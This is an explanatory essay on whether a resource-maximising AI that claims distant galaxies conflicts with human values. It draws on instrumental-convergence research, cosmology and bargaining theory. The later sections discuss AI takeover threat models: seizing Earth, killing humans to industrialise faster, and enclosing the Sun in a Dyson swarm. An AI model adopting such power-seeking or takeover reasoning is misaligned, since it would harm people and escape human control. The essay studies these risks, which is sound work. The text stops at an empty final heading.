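# Do Human Values Conflict with an AI That Takes Resources Beyond Earth?

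## The question and the scale of what lies beyond Earth

Nearly all the matter and energy that a technological civilisation could ever use lies beyond Earth, in the Sun, the other planets and the stars of this and other galaxies. Since 2008, several researchers have argued that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would have a reason to gather as much of this matter and energy as it can, almost whatever its goal. Most of their work concerns the danger to people as it does so. A different question arises if the AI poses no such danger. It might leave Earth, its people and its sunlight alone, and take galaxies hundreds of millions of light years away, turning their stars into fuel for a goal that no human shares. If nobody on Earth noticed, would people have lost anything they value?

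Some people think an AI that took distant galaxies would conflict with human values, because those galaxies could have held something better or could have stayed as they were. On the *indifference view*, most people care so little about distant parts of the universe that an AI taking them conflicts little or not at all with what they value. "Conflict" here means only that one party's getting more of what it values leaves another with less of what it values. Nobody has to fight, and the losing party need not even know. "Distant resources" covers everything beyond Earth, from the nearest asteroid to the furthest galaxy, and a person may care about the Moon or the Sun but not at all about an unnamed galaxy.

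The computing that companies have put into space so far is small in scale and close to Earth. The start-up Starcloud, for instance, launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. The announced plans are larger but still limited to Earth orbit. For example, Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

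### An agent that never has enough

An *unbounded optimiser* is an agent that can always achieve its goal better with more resources. If U(R) measures how well the agent achieves its goal when it controls resources R, then U(R′) > U(R) whenever R′ > R. U need not grow without limit. An agent whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible may gain roughly in proportion to its computers. An agent whose only goal is to be sure that one particular proof is correct gains less from each further check, but each check still raises the probability a little, so it too will keep going if it gives up almost nothing to get more resources. Such an agent stops only if more resources no longer help at all, or if it counts taking them as a drawback.

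In a 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that AI systems will want space, time, free energy and matter because having more of them helps with almost any goal. His example was a robot built to play chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It also benefits from getting these resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. He argued that certain means help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, he concluded that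 the first superintelligence "would likely have instrumental reasons to pursue open-ended resource acquisition".

Writers on extraterrestrial life have extended the idea to other galaxies. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, since an agent that values happiness or knowledge can produce more of it with more material. They allow one kind of exception, which is that an agent whose goal requires contact between the parts of an intergalactic civilisation gains much less from going far beyond its own supercluster of galaxies, because distant parts eventually lose contact with one another. They think the resources needed for expansion are a small obstacle, citing their earlier result that one solar system's resources would be enough to send self-copying probes to practically every solar system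 in a sizeable part of the visible universe. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, adds that even if advanced species tend to lose interest in worldly gain, their accidents with carelessly designed AI might be among the largest observable events in the universe.

Several philosophers doubt that capable AI systems must behave like this. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes between resources being useful to have and being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for hoarding, which would delay the milk. When Gallow models an agent with randomly selected desires, he finds that it leans towards choices that preserve those desires, leave less to chance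 and give it more options later, but he finds no better than even odds that it will choose to acquire resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent can want resources without being willing to do anything to get them. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that convergence scenarios presuppose one overriding goal, whereas intelligence stays adaptive in an unpredictable world by having many values. However, an agent with many values would still want more matter if more matter served each of them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that the outcome depends on the goals that future systems actually have, which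 human intentions and training will probably constrain.

Thorstad also challenges the best-known attempt at a mathematical proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward. They show that under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, an agent does at least as well by moving to where more options stay open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most such agents tend to avoid it, and Turner and colleagues conjectured that they would tend to accumulate resources as well. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents tend to enter it and stay. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to keep agents harmless, or counting states is a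 poor way to predict what a real agent would want.

These objections are somewhat weaker for distant galaxies. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank are largely about its depositors, and an empty galaxy has no inhabitants to wrong. An AI with ordinary decency might therefore take its resources freely. If the indifference view is right about human values, an AI that shared those values would have even less reason to hold back.

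*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly defends convergence. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, no general measure of power can both rank all its options and predict which it will choose. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants protection against a few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants better odds of a few good ones. But most agents that maximise expected utility will be tempted by nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly, unless they expect to do very well without it or gaining it requires a large sacrifice. An AI with no rivals and an unclaimed universe in front of it is about as close to that situation as any agent could come. Gallow's point about the drawbacks of seeking resources still stands, since whether a billion-year project is a large sacrifice depends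 on what the agent minds. The claim that capable AI systems must seek resources is therefore too strong in general, but it is hard to avoid for an unbounded optimiser that can expand with little sacrifice.

### How much there is to take

Earth has a radius (r) of 6,371 kilometres and lies about 150 million kilometres (d) from the Sun, so it receives πr²/4πd² of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. About 2.2 billion times as much energy misses Earth. Earth makes up about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass. Nearly all the rest is in the Sun, but Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the planets. The main asteroid belt, by contrast, has only about 3% of the mass of the Moon.

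Beyond the solar system the limit on reach comes from the expansion of space. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t relative to its scale today. A probe that leaves now at the speed of light c can cover, on today's map of the galaxies, at most the distance

$$R_{\max}=\int_{t_0}^{\infty}\frac{c}{a(t)}\,dt .$$

As the scale factor a(t) grows, each further year of flight covers less comoving distance, which is distance adjusted for the expansion of space. In the standard cosmological model, this growth approaches an exponential, so even an endless journey covers a finite comoving distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years and calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion, and Olson gives 16.7 billion.

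The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and the part within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion. The reachable part is therefore (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the volume, and it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass on the order of 2 × 10²¹, or about a hundred billion per galaxy. If the average star shines with a twentieth of the Sun's light (the same paper's rough figure, for blue light), the sunlight that falls on Earth is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of the starlight within reach. An AI that left Earth alone would give up almost none of the raw materials within reach, but that doesn't mean it would leave Earth alone.

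These figures are upper limits. In Olson's model the probes keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass, so at half the speed of light they get half as far and reach an eighth of the volume, perhaps 2.5 billion galaxies. Craft that coast get much less far, because the expansion of the universe reduces their speed relative to the galaxies around them. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) finds that an object needs to start at more than 1% of the speed of light to get beyond the Virgo cluster of galaxies, a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets launched so far. Slower craft would be limited to the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies bound to it by gravity. Other civilisations, if there are any, could block access to part of the rest. Ord also cautions that the standard model of cosmology is not settled, and that his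 limits may not hold if the expansion does not go on accelerating.

The stock of reachable resources is also shrinking, even without AI. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year. Out of 20 billion galaxies, about four a year pass permanently out of reach.

Physics also makes it likely that nobody would notice. *A causal limit to communication* applies the limit of 16.6 billion light years to the outward flight and the signal home combined. If a probe travels a distance R at nearly the speed of light, the light showing what it did there must travel another R to reach Earth, so the news can arrive only if 2R is less than 16.6 billion light years. This is true only within the inner half of the radius, which contains an eighth of the volume. No one on Earth could ever see what the AI did in the other seven-eighths.

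### The argument for conflict

The case for saying that such an AI conflicts with human values has five premises.

- REACH: the AI would take distant resources.
- EXCLUSION: what the AI uses is no longer available for other uses, or no longer as it was.
- CONCERN: what becomes of those resources makes a difference by the lights of human values.
- WORSE USE: by those values, the AI's use is worse than some available alternative.
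- WEIGHT: the difference is large enough to matter beside nearer concerns.

REACH is a claim about the AI and about physics, and it is fairly safe to assume for an unbounded optimiser with good enough probes. EXCLUSION needs stating because an agent can gain something without others losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Stars are different because their hydrogen can be burned only once. Olson's model goes further and gives the first civilisation to reach a place everything in it, on the grounds that self-copying probes would fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to fly between galaxies.

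An AI could keep a galaxy in storage for a trillion years, and nobody else could use it during that time. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation seeking to maximise its computation would do best to secure its material early and then wait. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to temperature, and the universe is cooling, so waiting could multiply the total computation by as much as 10³⁰.

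CONCERN can hold without WORSE USE. Someone might care about the fate of distant galaxies and still be content with what the AI does there, perhaps because she thinks any thinking being is better than lifeless rock. Someone who wants the galaxies left wild will object to almost any use, whether by an AI or by humans. Someone who hopes that people will settle them objects only because the AI got there first. Her objection depends on the word "available", because if no human project would ever have reached the galaxies, the AI has not displaced any human settlement. The strongest support for WORSE USE comes from those who count every unused star as lost happiness, which Bostrom calls "astronomical waste", though most people have probably never thought of stars that way.

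A defender of the indifference view can grant REACH, EXCLUSION and even WORSE USE. She denies CONCERN or, failing that, WEIGHT, and she only needs to do so for most people. People want health, company, safety, interesting work and a decent future for their children and perhaps for more distant descendants. Earth and a small fraction of the Sun's light can supply all of that, and nothing that happens ten billion light years away can affect it. Four galaxies a year already pass permanently out of reach, and hardly anyone who learns this feels worse off. The most ambitious version of the view also covers considered values, the ones people would hold after more information and reflection. It holds that people who learned the numbers would still not care, and that they would not be mistaken. The argument assumes that the AI really does spare Earth, and it applies much less to the Sun or the Moon,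 which people see, than to distant galaxies.

Denying CONCERN is bolder than denying WEIGHT, because even one small preference about distant galaxies refutes the denial for the person who has it. Denying WEIGHT is easier, but a small concern for each galaxy can add up when there are so many. Suppose a person gives one distant galaxy a billionth of the weight she gives Earth. If her concern adds up galaxy by galaxy, 20 billion of them weigh as much as twenty Earths, and WEIGHT holds. If she cares about all of them together hardly more than about one, their total weight stays near a billionth of Earth's, which is too little to count against the AI taking them.

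## When different values conflict over resources

Someone who cares a little about distant galaxies may still be better off when an AI takes them, if she gets something she cares about more in return. So an unbounded optimiser does not conflict with human values merely because its goals differ from people's.

Let U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome suits two parties, A and B. The parties conflict at an outcome if every possible change that raises U_A lowers U_B. If the same outcome is best for both, they have no conflict. The size of a conflict, which can be tiny, is the gap between what each party would get if it had everything its own way and what it gets under the best compromise open to them.

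### Red things and cubes

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. The two are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy, even though their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube.

Suppose one person wants 1,000 objects painted, another wants the same objects cut into cubes, and each job takes one unit of energy per object. With 2,000 units, both get everything they want. With only 1,000 units, their values are the same, but each object painted leaves enough energy for one fewer cube. Either person could still get everything they want alone, but if they share the energy equally, each gets half.

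Even then the conflict may not be serious. If the lover of red only wants ten red objects for her garden, ten units satisfy her and the remaining 990 make 990 cubes. Her values are *satiable*, because a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy them. The lover of cubes has *linear* values, so twice the resources allow twice the good, at any scale. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. The garden owner and the lover of cubes have resource-compatible views, although they want different things and draw on the same energy.

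Some disagreements have nothing to do with scarcity. If one person wants a particular vase red and another wants it blue, no amount of energy will satisfy both. The same is true if one person wants every galaxy left wild and another wants to use even one of them.

More power can also expose hidden conflicts. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, by AI Impacts, gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With far more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace people with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. The loser would suffer such a loss if the winner took everything, including Earth. If each had a galaxy, any loss would depend on whether they minded what happened in the other's galaxy.

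An unbounded optimiser competes with anyone who uses any energy. Someone who takes the indifference view has to concede this, but can still hold that human values and the AI's goal are resource-compatible.

### A bargain over near and far

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) is the fullest attempt to show how the universe could be divided between such values. Nardo starts with one person who wants to party at the weekend, raise children and be admired by peers, but also wants to maximise total wellbeing. No outcome that maximised total wellbeing would leave that person partying. But Nardo thinks each set of values could be 99% satisfied, the everyday ones near Earth and the more exotic ones in distant galaxies.

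He gives a small numerical example, with one side that cares mostly about near resources and another that cares mostly about far ones. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to the far-focused side, and y its share of far resources. The two sides score

$$U_{\text{near}} = 100(1-x) + (1-y), \qquad U_{\text{far}} = x + 100y .$$

If they split everything equally, x and y are both one half, and each side scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the near-focused side takes everything near (x = 0) and the far-focused side takes everything far (y = 1), each scores 100. Either side could score at most 101, by taking everything, so they still conflict, but this split leaves each side one point short of that maximum.

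Plenty of other divisions also beat an equal split for both sides, and a theory of bargaining has to say which one they would or should agree on. The standard answer comes from Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, published in 1950. As Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates it, a bargaining problem consists of the set of all pairs of scores that the two sides could reach by agreement, plus one further pair, the status quo, which is what they get if they don't agree. Call that pair (d_near, d_far). The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains,

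$$(U_{\text{near}} - d_{\text{near}})\,(U_{\text{far}} - d_{\text{far}}) .$$

Nash derived the product from four assumptions. The sides don't leave unclaimed anything that would benefit them both. If their positions are the same, they do equally well. Removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. The units in which each side measures its satisfaction don't matter either, so an AI that counted its satisfaction in trillions would gain no leverage. Roth showed that the first assumption can be replaced with one that looks weaker, that each side insists on doing better than the status quo, without changing the result.

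In Nardo's example the status quo is the equal split. Giving each side the resources it values most yields a gain of 49.5 for each, and the product of the gains is about 2,450. If the near-focused side kept a tenth of the far resources, it would gain another 0.1, but the other side would lose 10, and the product would drop to about 1,960. The Nash solution is therefore complete separation, with one side getting everything near and the other everything far. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a rival solution from different axioms. It gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain that side could get, and it leads to the same division here.

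### When the gains disappear

The far-focused side in this example could value all resources equally, wherever they are. If near resources made up 1/101 of the total, such an agent would give them a weight of 1 and far resources a weight of 100. The real fraction is much smaller. An unbounded optimiser would probably value resources this way. All the gains from the bargain would then come from the other side's attachment to what is near.

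Take that attachment away, so that both sides are linear and indifferent to location, and the scores become

$$U_A = (1-x) + 100(1-y), \qquad U_B = x + 100y .$$

These add up to 101 whatever x and y are. An equal split still gives each side 50.5, but any agreement that gives A more now gives B exactly that much less, so no bargain can make both better off than the equal split does.

Most people are presumably somewhere in between. In the table, the far-focused side's weights stay at 1 and 100, while the near-focused side's weights shift step by step from near to far. Each row shows the Nash solution with an equal split as the status quo.

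| Near-focused side's weight on near resources | Its weight on far resources | Far resources it keeps | Its score | Far-focused side's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 50.5 | 50.5 | 25% | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| 4.8 | 96.2 | 48.5% | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The third row describes the person from the previous section who values all the distant galaxies together as much as twenty Earths. She cares so little about any one galaxy that it is hard to distinguish from indifference, yet the gains from trade have almost disappeared, and she keeps nearly half of the far resources.

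Nardo's division is also fairly robust in the other direction. The near-focused side gives up every galaxy as long as it puts no more than about a third of its weight on far resources. Some conflict remains even when the bargain is good. Someone who puts a third of her weight on distant galaxies and gives them all up scores about 67 out of 101, which is better than she would do under an equal split, but she still loses a third of what she values.

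Two sides with linear values can sometimes gain by trading even if neither cares about location. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to make paperclips and another that wants to run simulations of flourishing lives. The first needs planets with iron and carbon for steel, and the second needs stars for energy, so they can swap planets for stars. Two sides may also gain by making something that serves both their values. If staples could be designed to hold paperclips, the makers of staples could offer to include some in return for a larger share of the metal. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such things hybrid goods. Their example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might suit people who care only about bliss nearly as well as people who care mainly about wisdom.

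They doubt that hybrids will help linear views much. If each view has a highly specific way to get the most value out of a unit of matter, a compromise design will probably be poor by both standards, and each side would do about as well by keeping its own share. Similarity between the views doesn't help either. Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is what matters, but they worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, since nobody can worship both deities in one act. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to fill the galaxies with its own kind of happy minds could be a worse trading partner for utilitarians than one that wanted only the iron.

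### Satiable values and the risk of losing

In Nardo's example, the gains come from location. Satiable values can also produce gains when the parties face risk. Suppose one party's satisfaction with a share r of all resources is r/(r + 0.0001), so that 1% of the universe makes it 99% satisfied. The other party's satisfaction is proportional to its share. If each already owns half, the satiable party has no reason to give anything up, because a smaller share would leave it very slightly worse off and the other party has nothing else to offer. But suppose that without a deal they will fight, and each has an even chance of winning everything. Each can then expect about 50% satisfaction from fighting. The Nash solution gives the satiable party about 1% of the resources and leaves both parties about 99% satisfied.

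A compromise can largely satisfy the weaker party even if it would almost certainly lose a fight. If it has one chance in a thousand of winning, the Nash solution gives it about 0.02% of the resources, which still leaves it about 70% satisfied. Tomasik makes the same point about an egoist who wants just one immortal copy of herself. She cares mostly about whether the deal goes through, and the probability of that could be vastly higher than her chance of winning the universe.

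This argument fails if the agents' values are not satiable. In another of Tomasik's cases, one agent wants only paperclips, a second wants only staples, and the first has twice the power of the second. If neither minds risk, the first agent values a guaranteed two thirds of the resources as much as a two-thirds chance of getting them all, so a deal would be no better or worse for either agent than a fight. Some agents would prefer to fight. If the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, an even chance of getting all the matter M is worth M²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

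Human disputes often leave more room for compromise than these. Tomasik describes two groups that want the same nearby resources but could both gain from a compromise. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. With an even chance of winning control, each side can expect 50 points out of 100. But the ecologists care more about species diversity and large animals than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could remove most of the suffering where the ecologists mind least, and each side might get 60 for certain. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the Nash bargaining solution on the curve that Tomasik assumes gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, instead of the 80 and 20 they could expect without a compromise.

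### Moral trade and its limits

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies deals that are possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the world is better for it. Even direct opponents can trade. Two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000, one to a gun rights charity and the other to a gun control charity, would both rather send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam.

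MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the whole universe. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary moral views, and a small group holds the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a utopia by ordinary standards, and the minority could settle all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. The minority could reach this arrangement by trade even if it were much smaller than the majority, just as a multi-millionaire who loves coins of Julius Caesar can end up owning most of them while controlling only a small fraction of the world's wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect advanced AI to make trade easier, since it could make contracts unbreakable and find deals that people would otherwise miss.

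The timing of the deal matters a lot, though. People who bargain while they are still poor by cosmic standards may settle for the goods they need most, which take few resources to provide. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once people are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last, and much harder to satisfy. The majority that would trade away its galaxies for very little today might therefore refuse to do so later. Whether ordinary wants behave this way is an empirical question.

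Some of the obstacles that Ord describes get worse with distance. A party to a moral trade needs to know that the other side is keeping its promise, and nobody can check on a galaxy a billion light years away in less than a billion years. It also needs to know that the deal changes what the other side does. An AI gives up nothing by promising to spare a galaxy it could never have reached. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop, and an AI could likewise claim galaxies it had no use for. A deal may also not suit people outside it. If the near-focused majority trades the galaxies to the AI, the person who wanted them left wild loses what she cares about without being consulted.

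Threats are a more serious problem. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and on those views most of the value of the future could disappear even if people spend only a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if someone could prevent such threats, compromise could lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except the linear ones.

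An AI's threats about distant galaxies would work only on people who care what happens there. Someone who is indifferent to those galaxies is therefore safer from extortion than someone who holds the total view, although an AI could still threaten Earth.

### Nardo's divided cosmos

Nardo uses the term "stratified utopia" for a future in which the resources near Earth serve everyday values and the distant ones serve exotic values. He pictures it as a series of shells. The innermost is a world much like the present one but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Shells further out have longer lives, material abundance and mechanical bodies. The outermost may contain nobody, only matter that serves some ideal people today could not understand. He estimates about a 5% chance that something like this will happen, which he gets by multiplying his probabilities for four premises.

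- *Efficient allocation* (75%): when values care about different resources, each resource goes to the values that care about it most.
- *Value composition* (50%): at the time of the division, everyday and exotic values are the dominant ones and have comparable influence.
- *Resource compatibility* (45%): they still want different resources at that time.
- *Persistence* (30%): the division lasts.

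Nardo defends the first premise by describing several ways the division might come about. In a market, people with everyday values would sell distant resources they don't care about. In a war, each side would spend its strength defending what it most wanted. An autocrat with values of both kinds would use each resource for whichever of his values it served best. The war case is the least convincing, since a side that wins outright need not leave anything to the other.

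An unbounded optimiser is relevant to the second premise. Nardo notes that a misaligned AI with an alien goal, such as making paperclips, would increase competition for the stars. People with far-focused values would lose out, since everyday values don't require distant galaxies. If the AI and the humans who hold the total view had equal power and split the far resources, those humans would lose half of what they want, and the near-focused majority would lose almost nothing. Nardo also lists alien civilisations as a threat, because they might leave humanity with only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, which could be too few to satisfy even everyday values. This is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which everyday values need only human-scale quantities.

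Under the third premise, Nardo points out that some commitments are tied to particular places. A religious person who cares about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges will not accept a copy elsewhere. He also reports that when he imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger, the part of him that enjoys parties is not pleased at all. However, people might tell their AI systems to make them as much money as possible, which would send a linear agent after the stars to serve a want that can be satisfied with less. Status also complicates this, because someone who wants to be richer than her neighbour never has enough. Nardo thinks this matters less than it seems, since people show off with expensive things and distant matter would be cheap.

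Tomasik gives his lowest figure to the division's persistence. A binding contract, or a technology that made defence easier than attack, could keep the division in place. But a later generation might want what its ancestors gave away, and by then the owners of the galaxies would be overwhelmingly stronger. Renegotiation would also be slow. Tomasik calculates that a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across, would need about 110 million years for each round of proposals and replies. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave.

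Only the third of these probabilities bears directly on the indifference view. The other three concern whether the division would happen and last, so the 5% figure does not mean a 95% chance that values conflict. One side could well seize everything even if the two sets of values are resource-compatible. The indifference view also doesn't require that people with exotic values get any galaxies, only that people with everyday values keep nearby resources.

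In the comments on Nardo's essay, one reader objected that it started from an attractive future and worked backwards to arguments for it, and that it described the shells in much more detail than how anyone would get there. The reader also expected a real war over values to end with one winner taking everything. Nardo accepted the criticism of his method and put the likelihood at perhaps 5 to 10%. A harder objection was that some people would hate other people's utopias. If one person sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another sees life in an environment run by AI as a kind of torture, there may be no compromise between them. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about scale, so distant resources would matter to them far more than Earth. He admitted he has no good answer for someone who cares only that there be no suffering on Earth, but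 he thinks such people are rare. He considers contested holy places a more common difficulty. Some people would mourn if the Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make room for it.

Those conflicts are over nearby resources, and more galaxies would not settle them. They are also conflicts among humans and would exist without any AI. The objection weakens the hope that everyone could be content more than it weakens the claim that people lose little when an AI takes distant resources. The difficult case for that claim is a person whose values apply everywhere, such as someone who wants no suffering in any galaxy, or no interference with any of them.

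### What each side can withhold

MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that the outcome of any bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what happens if they fail to agree. Nardo's example assumes that each side would have half of everything without an agreement. But nobody owns any galaxies today, so near-focused people have none to sell, and an AI that could reach the galaxies first would not need anyone's permission to take them.

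Suppose the AI takes the role of the far-focused side and can seize everything. The status quo is then worth 0 points to people and 101 to the AI. No agreement can offer the AI more than that, and the division that gave both sides 100 would leave it a point worse off. Now suppose people can resist, so that the AI would lose c points by seizing the near resources. Its status quo falls to 101 − c. The Nash solution then leaves people with a fraction c/2 of the near resources if c is less than 2, and with all of them if c is 2 or more. People therefore keep all the near resources if they can make the AI lose 2% of what it wants in a takeover. If they can't impose any loss and have nothing else to offer, they keep only what the AI chooses to leave them.

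## Whether an AI that wants distant resources would spare Earth

The indifference view is reassuring only if the AI would leave people Earth and its sunlight even when they couldn't force it to. If it takes those too, it conflicts with even the narrowest human values. For example, people can't raise children on Earth if the AI has taken the planet apart for materials.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

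In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of that gain comes from industrialising faster. Doing so as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a great many people, and Christiano thought that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

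He then asked how strong a preference would have to be to outweigh such a small gain. A trillionth of what humanity has is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI had one equally weak preference about humans, for or against them, that preference would outweigh the extra resources.

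Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives similar figures. He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. This fits the rate at which galaxies pass out of reach, which is one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion.

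An AI would need fewer resources to save people than to save Earth. Greenblatt thinks preserving the planet's environment would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boil would take even less, and scanning their brains to run them as software might take about a trillionth. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore keep them alive but still destroy Earth.

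### A small share still has a price

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues against a cruder hope, that AIs would leave Earth alone, even if they cared nothing for people, because the solar system is so large. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77 out of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he will not send it to anyone who asks, because the size of his fortune has very little to do with whether he wants to.

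Several readers objected that Arnault gives large sums to charity, about $100 million by one estimate. Another pointed out that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. Yudkowsky replied that he claims only that a powerful agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. If the AI does have an interest in people, the size of the solar system hardly matters, because it could keep them all alive on a small fraction of Earth's sunlight.

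The next hope is that the AI would trade with humans. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of these batches. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

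The theorem of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that Freedonia gains more by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem assumes each side can choose to be left alone. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was sometimes worth less than the hay they ate.

Let v be what the AI could produce for itself with Earth's matter and sunlight, h what it could get by trading with the people who live there, and c what it would lose by fighting them. An AI with no concern for people spares them only if

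$$h + c > v .$$

Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could turn $77 worth of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could. If so, the AI would gain more by taking people's resources than by leaving them alone, unless taking them had large enough drawbacks. One of his readers argues that the drawbacks could easily be large enough. The United States could occupy Costa Rica without much trouble but has no good reason to, and an AI that attacked people would have to fight them, break the law and lose the trust of other AIs to get atoms it could find elsewhere. Others replied that an AI with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone with almost no effort or risk. They also thought Earth's resources were worth more to the AI than they seem, because extra energy early on would let it send more probes and reach more stars.

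In the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, an AI that wants as much energy as possible would probably build a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors that catches nearly all of the Sun's light. Earth would go dark as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that the AI could leave a gap for Earth, but it would take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the AI would have to keep moving the gap through the swarm to keep it in line with Earth. The collectors also give off heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would get about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight through the gap.

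An AI might not bother to take the last fraction of the available resources. One of Yudkowsky's readers gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which often gives away points late in a game it is sure to win because its training rewarded winning regardless of the margin. The reader says that Go programs that try to win by as many points as possible play much more aggressively. An unbounded optimiser resembles those programs, but it can still care about people, because an agent that always wants more of one thing can also have a second goal.

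### What a month is worth

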